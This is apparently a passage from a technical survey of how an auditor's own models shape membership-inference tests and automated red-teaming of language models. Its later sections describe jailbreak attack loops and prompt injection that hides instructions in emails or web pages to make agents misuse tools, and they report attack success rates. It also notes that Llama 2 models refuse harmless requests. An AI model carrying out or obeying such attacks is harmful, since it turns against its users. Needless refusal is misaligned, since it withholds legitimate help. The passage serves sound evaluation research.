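A reference model could in principle correct for the date of a text. If old texts are easier than new ones by the same amount for both models, comparing the models cancels that difference along with the rest of the difficulty. So when using GPT-2 XL as the reference lowered Pythia's AUROC from 0.64 to 0.50, it may have hidden a real sign of training or removed a false one caused by the dates. Results on WikiMIA can't distinguish the two, because every member in it is older than every non-member.

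He and colleagues also used MIMIR, a benchmark that Duan and colleagues built to avoid this flaw. It draws members from the training part of the Pile, a large public text collection, and non-members from the part held out for testing. The targets were four Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile. The reference model lowered the average AUROC from 0.68–0.70 to 0.62–0.63, but did not push it below 0.5, the level of chance.

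The reference model's effect varies widely between kinds of text, which the averages don't show. For the largest Pythia model, using GPT-2 XL as the reference barely changed the AUROC on arXiv papers (from 0.66 to 0.67) but lowered it from 0.88 to 0.64 on GitHub code. An auditor who had tested the reference only on scientific papers would have missed the drop on code.

Even MIMIR may have group differences. On its mathematics texts, perplexity alone gave 0.91 for the smallest Pythia model and 0.86 for the largest, which has over forty times as many parameters. A larger model should memorize at least as much from the same data, so part of the separation probably comes from something other than training. Scoring the texts on GPT-2 XL alone would help to test this. GPT-2 XL did not train on the Pile, so if its perplexity also separated the two groups, they must differ in some other way.

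### When the tokenizers differ

*What Hard Tokens Reveal* tested what happens when an auditor of a fine-tuned model doesn't have the exact model that the developer started from. Its test takes the 20 to 30 tokens in a text that the target found hardest to predict, and counts the share of them to which the target gives a higher probability than the reference does. The researchers fine-tuned the targets on clinical notes and then swapped the reference:

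| Target | Reference | AUROC | Members found at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Its own base model | 0.884 | 38% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.872 | 28% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Gemma-2-2B | 0.525 | 0% |
| GPT-2 | Its own base model | 0.698 | 5% |
| GPT-2 | DistilGPT-2 | 0.667 | 5% |
| GPT-2 | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.600 | 0% |

Using a reference model from the same family lowered AUROC only slightly. For Qwen, though, the test found about a quarter fewer members at the strict threshold, which is the one that matters for accusations.

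The test collapsed with references from other families specifically because their tokenizers didn't match the target's. A tokenizer gives each piece of text a number, and the researchers fed the target's numbers to both models. The same number stands for different pieces in Qwen's vocabulary and in Gemma's, so Gemma in effect received scrambled text. It would have given nearly every token a tiny probability, so the target would have given the higher probability to almost every token of every text. If most texts then tie at the top score, no threshold can flag a few of them without flagging nearly all, which would explain the zeros in the last column. The result shows that this test needs matching tokenizers, but Gemma might still be a good reference for Qwen if each model read the text through its own tokenizer.

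Comparing scores from models with different tokenizers requires some care with units. Suppose two models give a text the same total log probability, −300, but one tokenizer splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 125. The perplexities are $e^{3} \approx 20$ and $e^{2.4} \approx 11$, so the second model looks much better even though both predicted the text equally well. Dividing both totals by the number of characters removes this discrepancy for whole-text scores, but a test that compares the models token by token would first have to align their tokens.

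Changing the reference model within the Qwen family moved the AUROC by 0.012. Retraining the target with different random seeds moved it more, from 0.884 to 0.828 and 0.827. But a new seed changes how much the target itself reveals, while a new reference changes only the measurement. For an auditor assessing one target, the relevant error is therefore the one from changing the reference.

### Fine-tuned models and their base models

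A good reference model is easier to find when auditing fine-tuning data than when auditing pre-training data. When a company fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own records, the auditor can often download the original, called the base model, and use it as the reference. The base model has the same tokenizer, architecture and earlier training as the target. If a record was already in the pre-training data, that affects both models, so comparing them cancels it out and leaves only the effect of fine-tuning.

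*What Hard Tokens Reveal* reports that the original GPT-2 had a perplexity of 51.9 on the clinical notes that the researchers later used for fine-tuning and 52.3 on the notes they held back, so the two groups were about equally hard for it. After fine-tuning, the perplexities were 7.7 and 11.9. The scores per token are therefore about $\log(51.9/7.7) = 1.91$ for members and $\log(52.3/11.9) = 1.48$ for non-members.

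Most of the score comes from the target learning how clinical notes usually read, which made it much better at predicting all such notes, including those it never saw. An auditor who expected unseen texts to score zero would see 1.48 as strong evidence of membership. To interpret the score, the auditor needs notes from the same source that the developer definitely did not use.

Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in a Pythia model that they fine-tuned on 10,000 synthetic lessons in the style of Khan Academy. Fine-tuning lowered the model's loss per token by 0.393 on members and 0.331 on non-members. The largest drops were on terms common throughout the subject, which appeared about equally in both groups. Averaging over the whole text gives these terms a lot of weight.

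The window method slides short windows along the text and calculates the share of windows in which the target model has a lower loss than the reference model. Each window counts equally, however large the difference in loss, so a huge gain on one word can't dominate the result. On the Khan Academy texts, this method had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.70 for the ratio of the two models' losses and 0.57 for the target's loss alone.

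These results are easier to trust than those on WikiMIA because Chen and colleagues drew both groups from the same distribution. They also ran a bag-of-words baseline, which uses only the words in each text and never queries the target. It scored 0.50 on the Khan Academy texts, so word choice didn't distinguish the groups.

On the Khan Academy texts and two similar sets, comparing the target with its true base model raised the AUROC by 0.14 to 0.19 over the target's loss alone. On WikiMIA, using GPT-2 XL as the reference lowered the AUROC by 0.14 to 0.18. The data and the exact scores differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a bad reference can lower the AUROC about as much as a good one raises it.

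Chen and colleagues report that their method still beats the alternatives when the reference is not the true base model, but its own accuracy could still fall in that case. Counting wins is also a problem if the reference is much weaker than the target. A strong commercial model would beat a small open one in nearly every window of nearly every text, so members and non-members would both score close to 1. Subtracting the average gap between the two models before counting wins might help, but the auditor would need suitable non-members to estimate that gap.

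An auditor testing for membership in pre-training data has no base model to download, because a model's weights are random before pre-training. The auditor has to choose an unrelated model as the reference or train new ones.

### Training many references

The most thorough method is to train references that match the target in everything except the texts in question. In the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues proposed in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, the auditor trains many such references, each on a random half of a large pool of texts. Any given text is therefore in the training data of about half the references.

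The auditor records every reference's loss on the text and fits two bell curves, one to the losses of the models that trained on it and one to the losses of the others. The score is the likelihood of the target's loss under the first curve divided by its likelihood under the second:

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{\mathcal{N}\big(L_{\text{target}}(x);\, \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2\big)}{\mathcal{N}\big(L_{\text{target}}(x);\, \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2\big)}.$$

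The extra models let the auditor measure how much the loss varies by chance. Suppose the target's loss is 2.70 on each of two texts, and the reference models average 2.75 on each text if they trained on it and 3.00 if they did not. On both texts, the target's loss is 0.30 below the average for models that did not train on the text. If the losses have a standard deviation of 0.1 on the first text and 0.5 on the second, the likelihood ratio is 79 for the first and 1.2 for the second. Models that never trained on the second text often have losses at least 0.30 away from their average, so the gap is almost no evidence that the target trained on that text.

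Hayes and colleagues wanted to know whether membership tests do badly on language models because auditors use poor reference models or because the language models reveal little about their training data. Despite the cost, they trained over 4,000 models with the GPT-2 architecture, from 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on text from a web collection called C4. Their largest pool held 100 million texts, about a thousand times more than in earlier studies of this kind.

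Hayes and colleagues found that LiRA clearly beat guessing, and that more reference models helped up to a point. Going from one reference model to eight raised the AUROC by 13%, going from eight to 64 raised it by another 8%, and doubling from 128 to 256 raised it by only 0.2%. But when they trained models in a typical way, with one pass over about 20 tokens of text per parameter, the AUROC stayed below 0.7 at every model size, even with 128 reference models. It was highest, at 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters, and only 0.553 for the largest model.

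This limits what to expect from weaker tests. An auditor of a closed model has at most a few unrelated references, so a much higher AUROC for single texts from pre-training data is a reason to look for other explanations, such as a difference in date between members and non-members. The limit applies to texts that the target saw once. When Hayes and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the AUROC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. Popular texts often have many copies on the web, so a model may see them several times. An audit can also exceed the limit by pooling many passages from one book.

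### A null target for the references

Trained references can matter even when the auditor has the true base model. *Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a model trained by on-policy distillation reveals which problems and solutions its developer used. In this method, a student model writes answers to problems and learns to match a teacher model's probabilities for each token. Only the teacher sees a correct solution.

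Lu and colleagues tested fifteen student models on mathematics, medicine and programming. For each record, they sampled eight answers from the student and compared its probabilities for the tokens with those of other models. With the base model as the reference, the average gap gave a mean AUROC of 0.520, close to guessing. With eight reference models given the same kind of training on other records, it gave 0.801. Comparison with the base model did not separate the effect of training on one record from the effect of training on all of them.

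A stricter score, which looked mainly at tokens where the student beat all eight references, reached 0.875. Using eight references instead of one accounted for 0.15 of that on average. On the five mathematics students, replacing references trained on the student's own data source with references trained on another mathematics collection lowered the AUROC by 0.04 to 0.17. These tests required access to the base model, the teacher and the training settings, which an outside auditor of a commercial model would not normally have.

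Lu and colleagues also checked whether their reference models could produce a signal by themselves. They put one of the eight reference models in the student's place and used the other seven as its references. None of the eight had trained on any of the records under test, so a sound method should give an AUROC of about 0.5. In this null-target check, the version of the attack that uses only the student's text gave AUROCs from 0.474 to 0.541, compared with 0.660 to 0.854 for the real students.

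With 512 members and 512 non-members, an AUROC at chance level has a standard error of about 0.018. The highest null result is a little over two standard errors from 0.5, which is unsurprising for the most extreme of several results. A similar control on two mathematics training runs, this time using token probabilities, gave AUROCs of 0.490 to 0.533. Together these results make it unlikely that the real students' scores came from a difference between the groups of records.

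The check works well here because the references closely resemble the students. It would be less informative in an audit that uses a small, old reference for a large, recent target. A null target that is also small and old might score 0.5 just because it is weak on the same texts as the reference. The null target could expose the errors in the earlier table only if it had about the same strength and training cutoff as the real target but had not trained on the suspect texts. Such a model may be hard to find for pre-training data.

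### Doing without a reference

An auditor can avoid these problems by not using a reference model, but then needs another way to correct for text that is easy to predict. One method divides the loss by the size of the text after compression with zlib, a file-compression program. Zlib detects repetition but, unlike a language model, doesn't measure how common a phrase is. On WikiMIA, the zlib method's AUROC was within 0.02 of perplexity's for every target that He and colleagues tested.

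Min-K% Prob averages the log probabilities of only the least likely tokens, usually the lowest 20%, on the assumption that a text outside the model's training data contains a few very improbable words. On WikiMIA, it did slightly better than perplexity for Pythia and OPT, and worse for Falcon and Llama 2. A refinement, Min-K%++, compares each token's probability with those of all the alternatives at that position, so it requires probabilities for the entire vocabulary, which few interfaces return.

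The neighbourhood attack compares the target's perplexity on a text with its perplexity on slightly altered copies. It scored between 0.58 and 0.66 on WikiMIA, which was at least as high as perplexity for every target, but it scored lower than perplexity on average on MIMIR. Another language model usually writes the copies, so the result may again depend on a model the auditor chose, as with DE-COP's paraphraser.

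SPV-MIA also uses altered copies, and it adds a reference model that the auditor trains on text generated by the target. The auditor doesn't have to find a suitable outside model, but the results can be erratic. In *What Hard Tokens Reveal*, SPV-MIA scored 0.836 on a Qwen model fine-tuned on clinical notes but only 0.527 on a Llama model fine-tuned on the same notes.

In Chen and colleagues' tests on the Khan Academy texts and the two similar sets, the methods based on loss, compression or the least likely tokens all scored between 0.56 and 0.61, while the simple ratio to the base model's loss scored between 0.70 and 0.78. Leaving out the reference therefore lowers scores considerably when the true base model is available. When it isn't, results from He and colleagues suggest that using no reference can work better than using a poor one. All these methods still need the target's token probabilities,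 which many commercial interfaces don't provide.

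## Estimating hidden probabilities with a surrogate and a text encoder

When an interface returns only text, an auditor can try to estimate the missing token probabilities from the words the target generates. He et al. designed PETAL (per-token semantic similarity) to do this with two of the auditor's own models. An encoder measures how close the target's next token is to the actual next token in the text. The auditor then converts that closeness into a probability, using a formula derived from a surrogate model whose probabilities are visible.

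### How PETAL works

Suppose the text under test begins "We all love". The auditor sends "We all" to the target and reads the first token it generates. If that token is "like", the target probably gave "love" a fairly high probability too, and if it is "hate", probably a lower one. The encoder measures the similarity between the generated token and the true one, which is 1 for identical tokens and lower for unrelated ones. The auditor then sends "We all love" and compares the next token in the same way. Every prompt contains the true text up to that point, so a wrong guess doesn't affect later ones.

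To turn similarities into probabilities, the auditor repeats these steps on the surrogate, for which He and colleagues used GPT-2 XL. The auditor then fits a straight line that predicts a token's log probability under the surrogate from its similarity, uses the line to estimate a log probability for each of the target's similarities, and averages the estimates. A high average, like a low perplexity, suggests that the target was trained on the text.

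Similarity and log probability rise together, with an average correlation of 0.765 on texts from WikiMIA. PETAL's AUROC on that benchmark was within 0.01 of true perplexity's for all four open models that He and colleagues tested. On a newer version of the benchmark, PETAL's AUROC was 0.67 for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct and 0.61 for Gemini 1.5 Flash, both commercial models.

### How the surrogate enters the score

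The published pseudocode fits a new line for every text. For a text $x$, let $\bar s_{\text{target}}$ and $\bar s_{\text{sur}}$ be the average similarities for the target and the surrogate, $\bar\ell_{\text{sur}}$ the surrogate's average log probability, and $b$ the slope of the line. A line fitted by least squares, the standard method, always passes through the average of its points. At a similarity of $\bar s_{\text{sur}}$, its height is therefore $\bar\ell_{\text{sur}}$, and the average estimate for the target is

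$$\text{score}(x) = \bar\ell_{\text{sur}}(x) + b(x)\,\big[\bar s_{\text{target}}(x) - \bar s_{\text{sur}}(x)\big].$$

The first term has nothing to do with the target. It measures how well the surrogate predicts the text, and it can change the ranking even when the target behaves identically. Here is an example with a slope of 3.7:

| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Target's average similarity | 0.45 | 0.45 |
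| Surrogate's average similarity | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Surrogate's average log probability | −3.0 | −2.0 |
| Score | −2.815 | −2.0 |

The auditor would conclude that the target more likely trained on text B, although the target's guesses were equally close on both texts. To match B's score, the target's similarity on text A would have to be 0.67.

A higher log probability from the surrogate raises the score, unlike one from a reference model, so a surrogate trained on a text could make that text look like part of the target's training data. To avoid this, He and colleagues chose GPT-2 XL, which was not trained on Wikipedia. But if GPT-2 XL is weaker on recent events, it will still raise the scores of WikiMIA's members relative to its more recent non-members, whatever the target has memorized.

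If the auditor instead fitted one line for all texts, every score would be the same increasing function of the target's average similarity, so any surrogate that gave a positive slope would produce the same ranking and the same AUROC. Later descriptions of PETAL don't always make clear whether it fits one line for all texts. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (Zhu and Yang, 2026) describes PETAL as learning a linear mapping on a surrogate and then applying it to the target. An auditor following this description could easily fit a single line and end up with a different test.

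The difference between the two versions depends on how much the lines vary between texts. If every text had the same line, the versions would agree exactly. In their main tests, He and colleagues cut the texts to 32 words, so each line is based on only a few dozen points and will vary partly by chance.

An auditor can measure the surrogate's contribution without querying the target by giving every text the same target similarity, as in the table, and calculating the AUROC. Any separation between members and non-members then comes from the surrogate.

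### The evidence that the choice of surrogate hardly matters

He and colleagues argue that the relation between similarity and probability is nearly the same in every model. They fitted lines for GPT-2 XL, Pythia-2.8B, phi-2 and Gemma 2 2B, which differ in age, architecture and training data, and found slopes between 3.47 and 3.83. These slopes describe each model's behaviour over the whole benchmark, but don't show how much the line varies from one text to another within a model. That variation lets the surrogate affect the ranking.

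Swapping the surrogate is a more direct test. He and colleagues report that the AUROC changed by no more than 0.06 across combinations of target and surrogate, which they call robust. But PETAL's AUROC for Pythia-6.9B on WikiMIA was 0.64, or 0.14 above chance, so a change of 0.06 would be more than 40% of that margin. For Llama 2 13B, whose AUROC was 0.58, it would be three quarters. The gap between the two commercial models, which He and colleagues interpret as a sign that Gemini memorized less, is also 0.06. Repeating the comparison with a second surrogate would show whether that gap is stable.

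The results change with the surrogate, which supports the reading that PETAL fits a separate line for each text. If it fit a single line for all texts, a new surrogate could alter the ranking only indirectly, for example if its tokenizer split the texts differently.

The choice of encoder made less difference. PETAL's AUROC was 0.64 or 0.65 with each of four encoders released between 2021 and 2024. At a 1% false positive rate, it identified only 3.9% to 5.4% of members.

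PETAL is less fragile when the target has memorized more. On a Llama model that an outside developer had fine-tuned on medical conversations, it scored 0.87, against 0.86 for true perplexity. A change of 0.06 would not alter the conclusion there. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) builds on PETAL for such targets. Its test measures how much a text's log probability changes when the auditor adds other material to the prompt. A text-only version replaces the log probabilities with PETAL-style estimates. If both estimates use the same line, the surrogate's log probability cancels when one is subtracted from the other, leaving only the slope. The paper reports a higher AUROC than PETAL's on all three datasets tested.

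### The gap between estimated and true probabilities

On the arXiv papers in MIMIR, PETAL scored 0.58 for Pythia-6.9B, while true perplexity scored 0.66, so the estimation lost half of the margin over chance (0.5). He et al. suggest that GPT-2 XL can't relate similarity to probability well in these papers because they contain a lot of LaTeX, the markup language scientists use for formulas. But computer code is also full of symbols, and on GitHub code PETAL scored 0.87, almost the same as true perplexity's 0.88.

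Another possible explanation is the formula for the score. Using GPT-2 XL as a reference model lowered the AUROC on GitHub code but not on arXiv papers, perhaps because the code in the training data was also easier for GPT-2 XL to predict. PETAL adds the surrogate's log probability, so it would benefit from such a difference on GitHub and gain nothing on arXiv.

A second set of results makes the picture less clear. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* reports a new run of PETAL on MIMIR, with a version of Pythia-6.9B trained on a deduplicated copy of the Pile:

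| Text | True perplexity, He and colleagues | PETAL, He and colleagues | True perplexity, new run | PETAL, new run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| GitHub code | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| PubMed Central | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Wikipedia | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Average of seven kinds | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

On GitHub code, using estimated instead of true probabilities lowered the score by 0.01 in one study and 0.17 in the other. He and colleagues also tested the deduplicated model on GitHub and got 0.86, so deduplication doesn't explain the difference. True perplexity gave nearly the same result in both studies, so the target's memorization doesn't explain it either. The cause must be the choice or length of the texts, or how each team estimated the probabilities. An auditor who reports a PETAL score therefore needs to state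 which surrogate they used, how they fitted the line, and how they cut up the text.

### Repeated sampling in place of a surrogate

PETAL works token by token, so the auditor has to know how the target's tokenizer splits the text. For this reason *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* classifies PETAL as grey-box, and the paper's results for Claude-4.5-Haiku don't include it. The paper's own method, SimMIA, works with whole words and doesn't use a surrogate. It asks the target for the next word many times and still uses an encoder to measure how similar the answers are to the true word.

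Niu and colleagues developed the idea further in WPMIA (word-level probability membership inference attack). If the target gives the true word in 20 of 100 samples, a simple estimate of its probability is 20%. With few samples, however, many words would never appear and would get an estimate of zero. WPMIA therefore gives partial credit to similar words. A sampled word with similarity $c$ to the true word counts as

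$$e^{(c-1)/\tau},$$

where $\tau$, usually 0.2, controls how generous the credit is. An exact match counts as 1, a word with a similarity of 0.8 as 0.37, and one with a similarity of 0.2 as 0.02. Suppose that ten samples include two exact matches, five words at 0.8 and three at 0.2. The estimate is then 0.39 instead of 0.20, so nearly half of it comes from the encoder's judgment of which words are similar.

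The choice of encoder can matter a great deal here. These are the AUROCs for Pythia-6.9B on the 64-word WikiMIA texts:

| Encoder | SimMIA | WPMIA |
|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| fastText | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Four newer encoders | 0.75–0.76 | 0.86–0.88 |

He and colleagues tried only the four newer encoders with PETAL. These give almost identical results, so swapping one for another would suggest that the encoder is unimportant. But Word2Vec, a method from 2013, brings both tests close to chance, possibly because it has no entry for many rare words and names, whereas fastText builds an entry for any word from pieces of its spelling. A swap test is more informative if it includes an encoder of a different type.

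### The example texts in the prompt

The encoder alone doesn't make WPMIA work. Without further help, its AUROC on the 32-word texts was 0.59, slightly below the 0.60 from counting exact matches. Most of the improvement comes from example texts that the auditor puts before the text under test. WPMIA estimates the text's log probability three times, once with nothing in front, once after seven known non-members and once after seven known members. The score is

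$$\frac{\ell_{\text{non-members}}(x) - \ell_{\text{members}}(x)}{\ell_{\text{alone}}(x)}.$$

All three log probabilities are negative, so the score is high when the text becomes less predictable after non-members than after members. With these examples, the AUROC rose to 0.85 with the encoder and 0.81 with exact matching.

The auditor therefore has to know some of the answers in advance. When Niu and colleagues deliberately swapped one example between the two groups, the AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.80, and swapping three reduced it to 0.49. Correctly labelled examples from GitHub gave only 0.57 when the test was on Wikipedia articles. Artificial examples, which an outside auditor might have to use, gave 0.75. Making them involves having GPT-4o write passages, which brings another of the auditor's own models into the test.

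The examples may also help the test detect a text's date, since an old text may fit better after WikiMIA's old members than after its new non-members. On the WikiMIA texts, WPMIA beat true perplexity by 0.21 for Pythia-6.9B. It had no such advantage on MIMIR, where both groups come from the same period. There it averaged 0.73 for the deduplicated version of that model, and true perplexity averaged 0.74.

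The results for commercial models come from WikiMIA-25, whose members date from 2015 and 2016 and whose non-members date from 2025. The scores may therefore reflect the texts' age as well as the models' training. WPMIA scored 0.91 for GPT-5-Chat, 0.78 for Gemini-2.5-Flash and 0.66 for Claude-4.5-Haiku.

Results for the same method also vary between studies. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* reports an AUROC of 0.87 for SimMIA on Claude-4.5-Haiku, but Niu and colleagues got 0.61 on the same model and benchmark. For GPT-5-Chat, they got a higher score than the original study, 0.83 compared with 0.76. Both studies used the same encoder and ten samples per word. The example texts may have differed, which can affect the results. In the original study's tests on Pythia-6.9B, SimMIA scored 0.78 with the non-members most similar to the text under test and 0.58 with the least similar. An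 auditor would have reached a different conclusion about Claude depending on which study they relied on.

Repeating such an audit is expensive. Niu and colleagues needed about 240,000 requests per commercial model to test fewer than 240 short texts, which cost $267 for GPT-5-Chat, $241 for Claude and $78 for Gemini. PETAL costs $0.003 for a 128-token text on GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, according to He and colleagues.

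### Comparing strings without an auditor's model

The N-gram coverage attack works without a surrogate or an encoder. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) give the target the first half of a text and ask it to continue, usually 50 times. One of their measures for comparing each continuation with the real second half is coverage, the share of the real second half that lies in runs of consecutive tokens also found in the continuation, counting only runs above a minimum length. If the second half has 100 tokens and the continuation reproduces two separate runs of 10, the coverage is 20%. The text's score can be the highest coverage among the continuations, since a single close reproduction is strong evidence that the target was trained on the text.

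The simpler comparison loses some accuracy on some texts but not on others. On WikiMIA, coverage scored 0.60 to 0.65 for four LLaMA models, 0.02 to 0.03 lower than the models' true loss scored. For a family of models fine-tuned on known instructions, coverage scored 0.72 to 0.85 and the loss scored 0.77 to 0.92. The method also doesn't need DE-COP's paraphraser, and in one comparison DE-COP took 2.6 times as long.

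But string matching doesn't solve the problem of dates. On WikiMIA-24, which compares old articles with articles written after March 2024, coverage scored 0.84 for GPT-4 and 0.83 for GPT-4o. Hallinan and colleagues built a harder benchmark from old and new versions of the same article summaries, so that the two groups cover the same topics. The scores fell to 0.57 and 0.55. Some of the drop may be because the new versions repeat wording that the models had already seen in the old ones, but it is too large to treat the first pair of scores as a measure of memorization.

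The auditor still has to choose the minimum run length, how much of the text to reveal and how to combine the continuations. Hallinan and colleagues chose such settings using 5% of each dataset, where they had labels for members and non-members. An auditor of a closed model may have no labelled texts, and would then have to fix the settings in advance or show that other reasonable settings give the same answer.

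## The attacker model in automated red-teaming

In automated red-teaming, one of the auditor's models writes the attacks, rather than supplying a baseline or estimating a hidden number as in the memorization tests above. A weak attacker model can therefore make the target look safe.

### How the attack loop works

The auditor starts with a list of harmful requests that the target should refuse. For each request, the attacker model writes a prompt designed to get a harmful answer, the target responds, and a judge model scores the response. The attacker receives the response and score and writes a new prompt, repeating this until it runs out of attempts. Some methods send each prompt on its own, while others build up a conversation with the target.

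Audits often use two judges. An inner judge gives the attacker feedback during the loop. A separate judge grades the responses at the end, and only its grades count towards the attack success rate.

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested how much red-teaming results depend on the attacker model. They ran four published attack methods on more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. The 22 attackers were all open-weight models, while the 29 targets also included closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each attacker worked on 50 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts per request. A request counted as a success if the final judge graded any of the responses as harmful. For each pair, they kept the result of whichever method worked best.

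When Panfilov and colleagues changed the inner judge but kept the same attacker, the success rate over 25 attempts stayed about the same. A better judge helped only when they had to pick the single most promising prompt.

### The capability gap

Panfilov and colleagues measured capability by a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test in subjects from law to physics. They converted the scores to logits before comparing them. The logit of a share $p$ is the logarithm of its odds:

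$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A score of 50% has a logit of 0, a score of 73% has a logit of 1, and a score of 27% has a logit of −1. Logits give more weight to differences near 0% and 100%. Going from 50% to 55% adds 0.20 to the logit, while going from 90% to 95% adds 0.75.

If $a$ is the attacker's score and $t$ the target's, the capability gap is

$$\delta = \operatorname{logit}(a) - \operatorname{logit}(t).$$

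It is positive when the attacker is more capable and negative when the target is. The model assumes that the logit of the attack success rate is a straight line in the gap:

$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{success rate}) = k\delta + b.$$

The intercept $b$ sets the success rate when the two models are equally capable, and the slope $k$ sets how quickly the rate changes with the gap. Converting the logit back to a percentage turns the line into an S-shaped curve. For their forecasts, Panfilov and colleagues used $k = 1.73$ and $b = -0.79$, which describe the median trend across their targets, leaving out four that fitted the pattern badly. With these values, an attacker that scores 50% on MMLU-Pro would do as follows:

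| Target's score | Gap | $k\delta + b$ | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | +1 | 0.94 | 72% |
| 50% | 0 | −0.79 | 31% |
| 73% | −1 | −2.52 | 7% |

The shape of this curve is more reliable than its height. Panfilov and colleagues also fitted a separate line to each target. Without the same four models, the median intercept of the 23 published fits is 1.23, which gives a success rate of 77% at equal capability instead of 31%. For Qwen2.5-72B, the fit gives 94% at equal capability and still 69% when the gap is −1. An auditor therefore can't use the forecast line to predict the success rate for a particular target.

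### What the 600 pairs showed

More capable models were better attackers. Their average success rate rose almost linearly with their MMLU-Pro score (rank correlation above 0.84). All the attackers succeeded more often on a second set of harmful requests, but success rates still rose with capability.

More capable targets were also harder to attack. The best success rate against them declined gradually as their MMLU-Pro scores approached the strongest attacker's score of about 62%, then fell sharply above it. A curve fitted only to Qwen2.5 targets closely matched the results for OpenAI's and Google's reasoning models, which were all more capable than any of the attackers.

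Attacker models' success correlated more strongly with their scores in subjects such as psychology than in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that good attackers may rely on persuasion. But models that do well in one subject usually do well in the others, so the correlations can't show which skill matters.

The capability gap also doesn't measure differences in safety training between model families. According to the separate fits, an equally capable attacker would succeed 94% of the time against Qwen2.5-7B but only 39% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B, although the two targets have similar MMLU-Pro scores.

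Only the three Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B fitted the pattern badly, and all four were much more robust than expected from their capability scores. When Qwen2.5-72B, which scores 62%, attacks Llama 2 7B, which scores 21%, the capability gap is 1.8. The forecast line predicts a 91% success rate at that gap, but the fit for Llama 2 7B alone gives about 12%. Panfilov and colleagues point out that Llama 2 models sometimes refuse even harmless requests, and that Llama 3 8B appears to have been trained against attacks. Later Llama models fitted the general pattern. Heavy safety training can therefore outweigh a large capability gap, though it may also cause more unnecessary refusals.

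The attacker model can also affect how effective an attack method looks. Crescendo, which gradually steers a conversation towards a harmful request, did worse in these tests than two simpler methods that used a similar number of queries. Panfilov and colleagues attribute Crescendo's original success to using GPT-4 as the attacker.

A direct swap shows how large this effect can be. In *Strategize Globally, Adapt Locally* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025), two attack methods, GALA and GOAT, targeted Llama 3.1 8B with different attacker models:

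| Attacker model | GALA | GOAT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87% | 80% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51% | 34% |

Switching attacker models changed the success rate by 36 to 46 percentage points, while switching methods changed it by 7 to 17. GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes misclassified partial compliance as a refusal, and it often wrote prompts that made the harmful purpose too obvious.

### A fixed attacker makes new models look safer

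Suppose an auditor tests each new generation of models with the same attacker, which scores 50% on MMLU-Pro. If the targets' scores rise from 27% to 50% and then to 73%, the predicted success rate in the table above falls from 72% to 31% and then to 7%. The auditor might report a tenfold improvement in safety, although $k$ and $b$ haven't changed.

The newer targets resist this attacker better, but people who want to misuse them can switch to newer attacker models. If attackers improve as fast as targets, the gap between them stays at zero and the predicted success rate stays at 31%. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* makes the related point that weak attacks reveal little about how vulnerable a system is.

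Panfilov and colleagues apply the same reasoning to human testers, whom they treat as a fixed attacker with a score of 89.8%. Their line predicts that people would succeed 31% of the time against an equally capable model and 11% of the time against one that scores 95%. This forecast is fragile because, near the top of the scale, an error of a few points in either score greatly changes the gap between them, and because a multiple-choice score is a poor measure of a person's ingenuity.

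Tests that use a fixed attacker can miss weaknesses in the target. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) tested several Gemini models against prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in material that the target reads, such as an email or a web page, to make it do something its user didn't ask for. In each of the paper's 100 scenarios, the attacker had to make the target use an unrelated software tool with exactly the right settings. Sixteen copies of the attacker model worked together in eight teams, sharing notes and their best attempts.

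The table shows the share of scenarios in which the attack succeeded within 150 queries. In the last column, each target is its own attacker.

| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash as attacker | Gemini 4 Argon as attacker | Target's own model as attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 97% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 69% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 66% | 27% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 13% |

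An auditor who kept using Gemini 3.6 Flash as the attacker would have found no successful attacks on Gemini 4 Argon. With Argon itself as the attacker, the attack success rate was 13%, and it rose to 34% with up to 320 queries.

In the last column, each model attacks itself, so the capability gap is about zero. This helps separate the effect of better safeguards from that of a widening gap. The rate fell from 83% for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 18% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which suggests that the safeguards improved. It then fell only to 13% for Argon, a difference that could be due to chance with 100 scenarios. Between the same two models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Argon, the fixed attacker's rate fell from 21% to zero, so it probably exaggerated the later improvement.

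Kurakin and colleagues also compared five attackers directly on Gemini 4 Argon:

| Attacker | Success rate against Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 3.1% |
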